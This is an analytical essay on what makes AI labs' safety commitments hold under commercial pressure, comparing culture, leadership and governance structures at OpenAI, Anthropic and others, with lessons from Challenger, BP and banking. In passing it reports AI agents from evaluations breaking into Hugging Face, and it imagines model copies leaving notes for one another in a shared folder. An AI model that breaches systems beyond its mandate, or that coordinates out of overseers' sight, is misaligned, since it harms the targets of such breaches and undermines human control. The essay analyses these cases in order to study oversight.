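# Culture, Leadership and Formal Structure in AI Labs: What Determines Whether Safety Holds Under Pressure

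## What culture, leadership and formal structure mean in an AI lab

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). OpenAI and Anthropic have written a public mission into their corporate charters, and both say that safety is central to it. They are also very expensive to run. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Bills on that scale give a company strong reasons to ship products on time.

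People who study AI labs disagree about what makes a safety commitment hold when a lab is under pressure to drop it. Some think it depends on the leaders and the habits that staff share, while others think it depends on boards, trusts and written rules. A third group thinks money and rivalry will override both.

### Culture

An organisation's culture is the set of assumptions and habits that its members share and act on without being told to. The standard account of how to study it comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, whose *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) distinguishes three levels of culture by how visible they are to an observer.

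Artefacts are the surface level of culture, meaning whatever a newcomer can see or hear, such as office layout, jargon, rituals and published lists of values. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risks and makes recommendations to leadership. An outsider can learn that the group exists, but not whether executives treat its advice as close to binding or as a formality.

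Stated values, which Schein calls "espoused" values, are the level below artefacts. One example is Anthropic's legally stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Stated values may guide conduct, or they may be rationalisations or hopes. Schein cites Hewlett-Packard, which preached consensus and teamwork while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

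The deepest level consists of assumptions so settled that members find the alternatives hard to imagine. One possible example at Anthropic is the belief that good safety research requires building frontier models, with commercial success helping to pay for them. Anthropic published this belief when it announced its governance structure, so strictly speaking it is a stated value. It would be an assumption in Schein's sense if staff no longer considered it open to debate, but a public statement isn't enough to establish whether they do.

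In this account, a group's assumptions start with its leaders. A founder proposes a way of doing things, the group tries it, it seems to work, and after enough repetitions people forget that it was ever a proposal. Some beliefs never get a real test of this kind, so the group's members can confirm them only by agreeing with one another. Beliefs about how to avoid an AI catastrophe seem to be a clear case, since no lab has had the catastrophe that would show its precautions to be inadequate. Leaders also hold executive power. A chief executive who uses his authority under the company's rules to delay a model is using formal structure, even if his reasons come from the culture.

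### Safety culture

The narrower term, "safety culture", comes from the nuclear industry. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident, and later had to define it because people interpreted it in so many ways. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4, defines it as the collection of traits and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives nuclear safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" and makes them "an overriding priority". The definition has changed very little since. The group took "overriding" to mean that an operator's safety policy should make clear that safety comes before production and project schedules if they conflict. It expected every operator to say it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination.

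INSAG-4 divides safety culture into the framework that management sets up and the response of the individuals who work within it. At OpenAI, part of the framework comes from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the company signed as a condition of its restructuring that year. It requires directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. An example of individuals' response comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, which drew on OpenAI's own disclosures. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". In July, agents from OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The advice would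 be evidence about culture if it reflected a habit of letting runs continue, but the responders may simply have misread what they saw.

There is a complication in the nuclear definition. Its drafters called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural", and Schein likewise counted charters and organisation charts among a culture's artefacts. On either usage, asking whether culture or structure matters more makes little sense, because one contains the other. To compare them, one has to take the written powers out and keep what remains: the part of a culture that governs how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other aims. (Safety climate, which is what staff say about this in surveys, is the usual measurable stand-in.)

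### The pressures, and the decisions they bear on

Five groups can make caution costly for a lab, though most of them can also push the other way.

- Investors want returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some would discount Anthropic's stock because the company must weigh other interests against theirs.
- Competitors can offer what a careful lab withholds. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University pointed to open-source Chinese models that will probably answer anything, and asked whether American labs would rethink their guardrails.
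- Customers can bargain over what they buy. The general public can't, as Anthropic itself observed, because people who bear a product's side effects often have no contract with its maker. Customers can also sit close to the top: according to Not For Private Gain, two directors whom OpenAI added after its restructuring run companies that are significant customers.
- Governments regulate labs and also buy from them. California used its leverage over the restructuring to obtain safety powers for OpenAI's nonprofit, while a defence ministry may want fewer restrictions on use.
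- Staff can leave, protest or refuse. They are also often shareholders. By OpenAI's *Our structure*, current and former employees and investors together held 47% of the company when the restructuring closed, so employees who care about safety may also lose money from a delay.

These pressures affect a fairly short list of decisions: whether to release a model, whether to start or pause a training run, how long to test, how much computing power to give safety researchers, which contracts to sign, and what to disclose. A cancelled launch makes the news, but a lab need not announce that it has cut a week from testing or moved processors from a safety team to a product team. Public evidence about AI labs is therefore mostly about releases and contracts, and it probably misses many of the cases where labs yield to pressure. INSAG-4 treats these less visible decisions as central, and calls for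 enough staff and money that people can do safety work "without undue haste or pressure".

### Formal structure: who can overrule whom

Formal structure consists of the powers and duties that an organisation sets out in writing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows three roles from older high-risk industries. A named risk owner manages each risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about it, and an audit function, isolated from peer pressure, challenges those decisions. The audit function is a formal structure meant to counteract peer pressure, which is part of an organisation's culture.

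Most of the formal structure at the labs comes from frontier safety frameworks and corporate law. A frontier safety framework is a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards or pauses each one calls for. The company writes this policy itself and can usually rewrite it. Under corporate law, OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic has acknowledged that this form lets directors weigh the public interest but leaves stockholders as the only people who can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, and OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation are attempts to change who the directors answer to.

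| Lab | Who can overrule its management | Who can replace those people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, on safety and security; the company's board | The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Its board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for a majority of directors; stockholders, with founders holding 50.1% of votes, for the rest |
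| Google DeepMind | The management and board of Alphabet, its parent | Alphabet's stockholders, with its two founders holding a majority of votes |
| Meta | Its board | Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, through majority voting control |
| xAI | The management and board of SpaceX, its parent | Elon Musk, through voting control of SpaceX |

The OpenAI row is based on the California Attorney General's memorandum, and the Anthropic row is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares. The other three rows are less certain because they give only what is commonly reported about who controls each parent company and are not backed by a governance document from late 2026. As far as is publicly known, none of those three labs has a counterpart to the trust or the Foundation.

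Some of the powers in the table control decisions much more directly than others. OpenAI's committee can halt a particular model, even one that meets the company's own thresholds for release. If the committee doesn't step in, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic's trust has no comparable power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires decisions such as a risky release to go to the board.

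The body at the top of each chart may not be independent of the people below it, either. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the board of the company they oversee. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together, according to the commentator thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

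### Why cause is hard to establish

If a lab delays a dangerous model, it would be useful to know whether its people or its rules caused the delay. This is usually impossible to tell, for several reasons.

Five labs are too few for the statistical comparisons that researchers run across hundreds of hospitals or oil platforms, and these five differ in age, wealth and business model as well as in governance.

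The decisions are also mostly secret. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that judging a company's governance is hard because the law requires so little disclosure. Much of what is known has come out by accident. Kolter testified in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain, which published the remark, noted that the dates and reasons remain unknown. Kolter added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. A count of formal vetoes would therefore understate what the committee does, and would miss any case in which managers held a model back because they expected an objection.

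Labs describe their own governance in flattering terms (OpenAI claims to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry), and much of the detailed criticism comes from groups campaigning for a different outcome. Both sides may have their facts right, but each chooses which facts to publish.

The main problem is that the same people tend to shape both culture and structure. Anthropic's leaders designed its trust, and the company's board picked the first trustees. People who worry about AI risk build safeguards, staff them with others who share the worry, and attract employees who like both. When such a company behaves cautiously, the caution could come from the safeguards or from the convictions that led people to build them. If it comes from the convictions, the safeguards might add little. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals",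 which suggests that even a well-drafted structure depends partly on culture.

### Divergent cases

One way out is to look for decisions on which a lab's culture and its formal structure pointed in different directions.

| | Structure favours caution | Structure favours going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture favours caution | Both predict caution, so a cautious outcome can't separate them | Divergent case: caution suggests that culture was stronger, going ahead that structure was |
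| Culture favours going ahead | Divergent case: caution suggests that structure was stronger, going ahead that culture was | Both predict going ahead, so that outcome can't separate them |

Only the cells where culture and structure favour different decisions can be used to separate their effects. The other two, where they favour the same decision, can help test whether outside forces override both. If a lab's people and rules all favoured caution and it went ahead anyway, outside pressure was probably the reason. The same is true if a lab held back when neither its people nor its rules favoured caution.

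An observer has to establish what a lab's culture favored from evidence that predates the outcome, such as staff letters, surveys or earlier conduct. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the lab's cautious decision is used to prove that its culture was cautious. When culture, leadership and formal structure diverge, outside pressure can also favor one side, making it harder to tell what decided the outcome. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, both staff and investors demanded his return, so his reinstatement within days can't be attributed to culture alone.

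### What counts as resisting pressure

Labs often present ordinary decisions as sacrifices, so the word "resisted" needs a test. Three conditions seem reasonable.

The refusal must have actually lost the lab revenue, market position, a contract or political favour. Kreps made the same point about Anthropic, telling Boston 25 News that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success don't conflict in most daily decisions, so those decisions don't count. Neither does a warning to investors that such losses may arise someday.

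The lab must also have had a choice. Holding back a model takes no resolve if the model doesn't work or a court has forbidden its release.

There must also be a documented reason, preferably from before the outcome was known, because companies delay products over bugs, chip shortages and marketing schedules, and can easily add a safety rationale later.

The two delays that Kolter described show how demanding this is. OpenAI presumably had the alternative of releasing the models on schedule. But nobody has published what OpenAI lost by delaying or why the committee asked for the delays, and Kolter also testified that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority. The delays are good evidence that the committee uses its power but weak evidence that it can withstand pressure, since by his account it may have faced little.

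Claims that a lab gave in to pressure need a similar check. A lab has not given in if it dropped a safeguard because it learned that the danger was smaller than it thought. The claim needs evidence of an earlier commitment or a recorded internal objection, and some sign that pressure, rather than new findings about the risk, changed the decision.

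## The view that leaders and shared norms decide

The case for leaders and shared norms starts from the fact that people who write rules can't foresee every situation. The economist David Kreps built a theory of corporate culture on this point in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains the theory using employment as an example. No contract can list everything an employer may need from an employee, so it gives one side, usually the employer, the authority to make many decisions later. Employees will accept this if they trust the employer to use that authority fairly. The employer has a reason to do so, because a reputation for fairness is worth keeping.

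A reputation only works, though, if people can tell whether the employer has behaved well, and in a situation nobody foresaw, they may not agree on what behaving well means. Kreps's solution is a principle that everyone knows in advance. He defines culture as partly this principle and partly the way an organisation communicates it to superiors, who have to apply it faithfully, and to subordinates, who can then check whether they do. The reputation belongs to the firm and not to any one manager, so even a chief executive who expects to leave in a few years can have a stake in protecting it.

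Suppose a lab is a week away from releasing a model that scores below every danger threshold in the lab's frontier safety framework. During the last tests, engineers notice that copies of the model have begun leaving notes for one another in a shared folder. The notes look harmless, but the framework has no category for them, so someone has to judge whether to release the model.

If everyone at the lab knows the principle "we don't release behaviour we can't explain", the engineers will report the notes and expect a delay. If the chief executive launches anyway, staff will see him break the principle and will trust him less the next time. Another lab could have an identical framework but a different known principle, "release, watch and fix". There, the same engineers will expect a launch with some extra monitoring, and may not think the notes worth raising. Kreps's theory therefore explains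 why shared principles matter when the rules don't settle a decision, but it gives no reason to expect the principle to be cautious.

In *Building an Equilibrium* (2021), Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues tested part of this idea in a laboratory. They paired participants as buyers and sellers in a repeated trading game, told them the game would change in some unknown way, and let each pair write a non-binding agreement before they started. Some pairs wrote a narrow rule that fitted the game as they knew it, while others wrote a broad principle. After the change, the pairs with principles earned more. They were more willing to do what their agreement required, though no more likely to agree on what that was.

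The researchers then prompted other pairs to write principles, and more of them did. These pairs coordinated better on quality right after the change. But some buyers paid less than the sellers expected, conflicts followed, and long-run earnings didn't improve. The game was about money and involved no formal contracts, so it can't show whether principles would work better than rules at a company that has both. It suggests that publishing a principle isn't enough for a lab to benefit from it.

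### How a leader's habits reach a launch decision

When an engineer finds a problem, the report usually goes through several managers before it reaches the person who decides on a launch. A leader's everyday behaviour can affect what each manager passes on.

The process begins with what leaders reward and ask about. If a chief executive asks each week only whether the launch is on schedule, staff will learn his priorities from that and not from the published values. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with past industrial disasters, argues that targets in the AI industry reward releases and growth, while safety reviewers lack a veto.

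Staff then infer what their managers want to hear, and keep quiet without being ordered to. Meta's chief operating officer once named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, later testified that the company had systematically ignored internal findings about Instagram's effect on teenage girls' mental health. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff there who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI.

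These inferences affect which problems people report. According to Kroll and colleagues, employees are especially likely to hide bad news when it might affect output or when they have no solution to offer. Their example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would damage the bank's bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in the run that followed.

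The people who make the final decision may therefore see a reassuring report and approve it in good faith. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on boards and committees. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models by asking for more data, but it can't easily ask for data about a problem no one has mentioned.

A dedicated safety team doesn't necessarily fix this. The essay *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* argues that separate safety teams can become so absorbed in regulatory compliance and policing their colleagues that they miss larger risks. It cites the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples, while acknowledging that both had complex causes.

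### Which qualities in leaders would matter

If this view is right, a few qualities in a lab's leaders should make a large difference, and each should be visible in what the leaders do.

Candour with overseers matters because a board or regulator can act only on what it knows. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. Boeing didn't tell pilots about key differences in the new aircraft's version, and Kroll and colleagues connect this to the fatal accidents that followed. A candid lab leader would volunteer a damaging test result while the board could still stop the release.

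A leader who welcomes bad news will hear about problems earlier, when fixing them may take a few days and not require cancelling a launch. The best evidence that a leader welcomes it is probably what happened to the last few people who brought unwelcome findings. If they kept their budgets and promotion prospects, others have reason to report problems too.

Tolerating dissent is different, because a dissenter may have no new facts and simply think the decision is wrong. Whoever wants to launch then has to answer the objection. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems until May 2024. When he left, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leaders who tolerate dissent give their critics the resources to do the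 work and sometimes decide in their favor.

None of this will change an outcome unless leaders also accept lost revenue. Kroll and colleagues illustrate this with a junior pilot who overrides a senior one. The override holds only if the organisation has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. At a lab, the evidence would be a release or contract that leaders had given up on safety grounds. Willingness to lose revenue seems the hardest of these qualities to fake.

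The last quality is keeping promises when that is hard. Suppose a chief executive has promised four weeks of outside testing, and a rival releases a similar model in the second week. The testers will carry on if he has kept such promises before, but otherwise they may start cutting their plans before anyone tells them to. He shows this quality by either keeping the promise or changing it openly, with reasons, before it becomes inconvenient. This only works for specific promises, since nobody can tell whether he has broken a vague one.

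### Challenger

The classic case of norms overriding sound rules is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the seal's history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), using NASA's records and interviews.

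NASA had demanding rules. Before each flight, contractors had to certify their hardware in a series of formal reviews, and engineers had to analyse any anomaly. The design standard for the joint allowed no damage to the O-rings, but an early flight came back with one partly eroded. Engineers studied the erosion, concluded that the safety margin was large enough, recorded it as an acceptable risk and flew again. The shuttle returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the process and accepted a little more each time.

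Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a known departure from its own standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures well below those of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

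Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the rules, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule. Every review took place and every form was signed, but over several years the people applying the rules had changed their idea of what counted as safe.

This is strong evidence that good rules aren't sufficient. It's weaker evidence that culture was the deciding factor, because Vaughan's explanation also included NASA's budget and schedule pressures and a structure that scattered information between teams. Kroll and colleagues, who treat the launch as a limit case, conclude that a culture which permits dissent is necessary but not sufficient. Thiokol's engineers did speak up, but they lacked the power to affect the decision.

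Something similar could happen at an AI lab whose staff see a model misbehave in tests, judge that it did no harm, and tolerate more from the next model. To show that a lab's standard had been slipping this way, a researcher would need to trace a series of decisions, as Vaughan did. A single decision, such as the advice OpenAI's responders gave in June 2026, isn't enough evidence.

### What research on leadership has measured

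The psychologist Sharon Clarke's meta-analysis *Safety leadership* (2013) pools the results of many earlier studies to compare two styles of leadership in ordinary workplaces. Transformational leaders set an example, inspire staff and encourage them to think for themselves. Active transactional leaders set clear expectations, monitor the work and correct errors before they do harm.

Transformational leadership was associated mainly with safety participation, which covers voluntary acts such as raising concerns or helping colleagues work safely. Active transactional leadership was also associated with compliance with safety rules. Safety climate mediated part of the association between leadership and behaviour, as the mechanism described above would predict. Clarke concluded that a combination of the two styles was probably best.

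The pooled results are correlations, so they can't establish that leaders caused the behaviour. Researchers in this field also tend to ask the same workers about both their managers and their own conduct, which can inflate the association. The meta-analysis covered safety behaviours rather than accidents.

A bigger limitation for AI labs is that the typical study examines whether supervisors get workers to follow procedures and speak up, which provides little evidence about whether a chief executive will turn down a large contract. The finding on compliance is also ambiguous support for this view, since setting expectations and monitoring whether workers meet them is close to what formal structure does.

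### David Robinson's charge against OpenAI

David Robinson published the essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He thought the company's main problem was its culture, even though he had helped write its rules. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

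In his account, OpenAI succeeded through trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. It looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In his view, the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable.

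The reasoning seems sound, though limited. A company that relies on failures to find weak guardrails will have some failures, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a single one can be. Robinson agreed in a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the method had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks it no longer works for agents, which take actions in the world.

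Iterative deployment looks like a principle of the kind Kreps described. It gave staff a known way to handle unforeseen situations, and it suited products whose mistakes did fairly little harm. Kreps expected an organisation's culture to be a product of its history, which may be why a company would keep such a principle after it no longer suited the company's products. Robinson's explanation is more about character. He wrote that OpenAI's safety approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and that the company now needs a humility that doesn't come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes both remarks. Robinson also described his colleagues as smart people who work hard and try to make good choices.

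OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson added that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

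The reply has some merit, because OpenAI had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its internal safety tests, and so had caught at least one problem before release. But one would also expect better monitoring from a company that improves its guardrails after each failure, so most of the reply is compatible with Robinson's description.

He wants labs to learn from nuclear plants and airports, where layers of redundancy keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. But those industries also learned a lot from accidents, which weakens his argument. Kroll and colleagues cite a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood". The difference may be that aviation turned its failures into lasting procedures, and that no single crash could threaten everyone.

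The other weakness is that his remedy isn't mainly cultural. He told WBOI that government could make redundancy an expectation. If an outside requirement can produce the care that OpenAI's culture lacks, culture matters less than his essay's title implies.

### The case Anthropic's founders make for themselves

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, make the positive version of the argument. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it's better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. He argued that if the new company behaves well and succeeds, others will copy it, which he calls a race to the top.

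This account gives much weight to trust and shared purpose. People who believe their colleagues want the same thing can spend less time on internal politics. Amodei said Anthropic had slowed its hiring partly to protect that trust and shared purpose, which rapid growth can dilute. In February 2026 he told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, that he spent perhaps a third of his time or more on the company's culture. He also said he addressed the staff every couple of weeks and tried to be frank about the company's problems.

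This method fits the mechanism well, because staff should be more willing to speak frankly when their leaders do. But it provides limited evidence, since a founder's description of his own company is a stated value in Schein's sense and is easy to give. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). One resignation letter can't establish what the culture is like, but it does show that a stated commitment to safety didn't remove the pressure for everyone.

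Amodei has also called for the whole industry to slow down. This is more candid than most chief executives would be, but a lab gives up much less by slowing down alongside its rivals than by slowing down alone.

Even if the founders are right about themselves, they also hold a voting majority, so a cautious decision at Anthropic could reflect both their values and their power to enforce them. A decision in which staff or leaders without that protection had resisted pressure would make a more convincing case for culture.

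### Whether "culture" explains anything

Critics can object that claims about a lab's culture are often circular, because they treat the outcome as proof of the culture that is meant to explain it. Robinson's essay comes close to this when he writes that "an environment where things like this can happen" is no place to grow artificial minds. He had years of inside knowledge, but a reader who knows only about the failures can't use them both to diagnose the culture and to test the diagnosis.

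People who hold the view can reply that some complaints predate the failures. Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Kokotajlo's remarks came that August, both well before the agent incidents of 2026. This timing gives the view some support, but Sharma's letter shows that staff at a lab with a different reputation make similar complaints, so complaints alone can't predict which lab will fail. People who resign are also more likely to be unhappy than those who stay.

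Vaughan's method is better, since she relied on documents that engineers had written before the shuttle was lost. But she chose the case because of that loss, and nobody has counted the organisations that normalised deviance without having an accident. Surveys can avoid this circularity because they measure safety climate before accidents happen, and in other industries those measurements predict accidents. The objection therefore defeats many public claims about the culture of particular labs, but it leaves open whether culture matters.

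### Whether a lab can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a tool. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. They argue that a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and that a company can't introduce one with a predictable effect on risk.

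Their best example is the official critic, whom some high-risk industries appoint to look for worst cases and question safety claims. A lab could easily create such a post. But in experiments on group decisions, appointed devil's advocates have had limited effect when their dissent wasn't authentic or when others saw it as a procedural exercise. A critic who lacks independence, information, influence or protection from retaliation may appear to provide scrutiny without changing anything. Similarly, Gibbons and colleagues' prompted pairs wrote down principles but then didn't live up to each other's expectations.

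People who favour the cultural view can accept most of this. Kreps thought that a culture evolves within an organisation, and Schein thought that it forms as a group repeats what has worked. *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* presents an economic model in which firms exist because culture is sometimes more efficient than detailed contracts, and the model implies that cultures are hard to change. None of these accounts depends on a lab being able to create a culture by decree. Kroll and colleagues also report that some team training does improve safety, when it helps people get past hierarchy and rigid roles.

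If a culture takes years to form and can't be copied, this view offers little to a regulator or to a new chief executive who inherits a careless lab. It may explain why one lab is safer than another without showing how to improve the worse one.

Kroll and colleagues recommend that an organisation agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that staff don't have to argue each case again under pressure. This agreement could be an unwritten norm, but it would be more dependable if the organisation wrote it down and gave a named person the power to enforce it. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, goes further and argues that structure creates culture.

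## The view that formal structure shapes culture

Hopkins makes this argument in *Organising for Safety: How Structure Creates Culture* (2019). He sees culture more as what people in an organisation collectively do than as what they believe. Managers can't order people to believe something, but they decide who reports to whom, who controls a budget and what earns a bonus. If these arrangements make careful work the normal way to do the job, most people will work carefully, and their attitudes will tend to follow. If a chief executive gives speeches about safety but pays managers for output, the managers will probably put output first.

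If culture just means shared practice, the claim that structure shapes culture is true by definition, because any rule that changes what people do changes the culture. The claim is more interesting if culture means shared assumptions, as it did for Schein, because Hopkins must then also argue that changing behaviour changes attitudes. This is plausible, since people tend to find reasons for what they already do. But staff can follow a rule for years while thinking it pointless, and they may drop it once nobody is checking.

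### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

Hopkins's main example is the oil company BP. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP was then very decentralised. Business unit heads had wide freedom in how they met their financial targets, and a site's safety and engineering specialists answered to the managers whose spending they might need to question. In 1999 head office had told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. When BP rewarded managers for safety, it mostly measured injury rates, which reflect falls and cuts but are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Texas City's injury rate in 2004, the year before the explosion, was the lowest in its history.

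None of this required anyone to be callous. A manager who put off maintenance was meeting the target BP had set him, and an engineer who objected had to raise the objection with his own boss.

In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP, killing 11 people. BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, then created a central function called Safety and Operational Risk. Its specialists worked inside the operating businesses and had the right to intervene in operations. They reported through their own line to a head who reported to Dudley. An engineer who wanted to stop a job no longer had to persuade the manager responsible for finishing it.

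BP's reorganisation illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence for it. The company had also just changed its chief executive and suffered an accident that would cost it more than $60 billion. Either could have made its managers more careful even if the reporting lines had stayed the same.

### The Columbia investigation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem, much as it had once accepted damage to O-rings. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them.

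The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Its main organisational remedy was a structural change, the creation of an independent technical authority funded from NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them.

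The power over waivers matters most because normalisation of deviance happens through a series of exceptions. Under the old arrangement, the shuttle programme could waive requirements that stood in the way of a launch it wanted. The board wanted someone with no stake in the launch to sign each exception. Deviance could still become normal, since independent engineers can also get used to damage that has never yet destroyed a shuttle.

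This kind of structure can get an objection to the top, but the leader there still decides whether to act on it. Before the Challenger launch, the officials who gave the final approval never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard them out and overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely.

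### Risk managers in the financial crisis

Accident investigations start with a disaster, so they can't show how often a similar structure was harmless. Banking offers better evidence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 74 of the largest publicly traded US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and used public filings to build a risk management index for each one.

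The index was higher if a company had a chief risk officer, and if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid. It also reflected how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. The economists combined these measures into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible.

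Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better operating and stock market performance. They also had lower tail risk, which the study measured by how far a company's shares fell on their worst days of the year. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was followed by lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

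This is probably the strongest evidence for the structural view, because the economists measured structure before the crisis and included the banks that came through it well. It doesn't rule out culture as an explanation, since a cautious bank may be more likely both to appoint a strong risk officer and to avoid bad loans. Statistical methods can remove constant differences between banks, but they can't easily account for a new chief executive who changes risk oversight and lending at the same time. Some of the index may also reflect culture, because a bank that pays its risk officer nearly as much as its chief executive shows how much it values the job.

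*This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, gives another reason for caution. Banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 crisis also tended to do badly in the crisis that began in 2007. The economists suggested that the cause was a lasting feature of these banks, such as their business model or risk culture.

Culture and formal structure can often each explain the same failure. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model when a stress test gave an unwelcome result, which looks like a cultural problem. It also had a gap in its formal structure, with no chief risk officer for most of 2022, the year before it collapsed.

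### What the view prescribes for labs

Banks and many other companies organise oversight into three lines of defence. The first line is the teams that create a risk and have to manage it, which at a lab would be those training and releasing models. The second is the risk and safety specialists who set standards for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what they claim. It reports to the board so that the managers it is checking don't control its findings.

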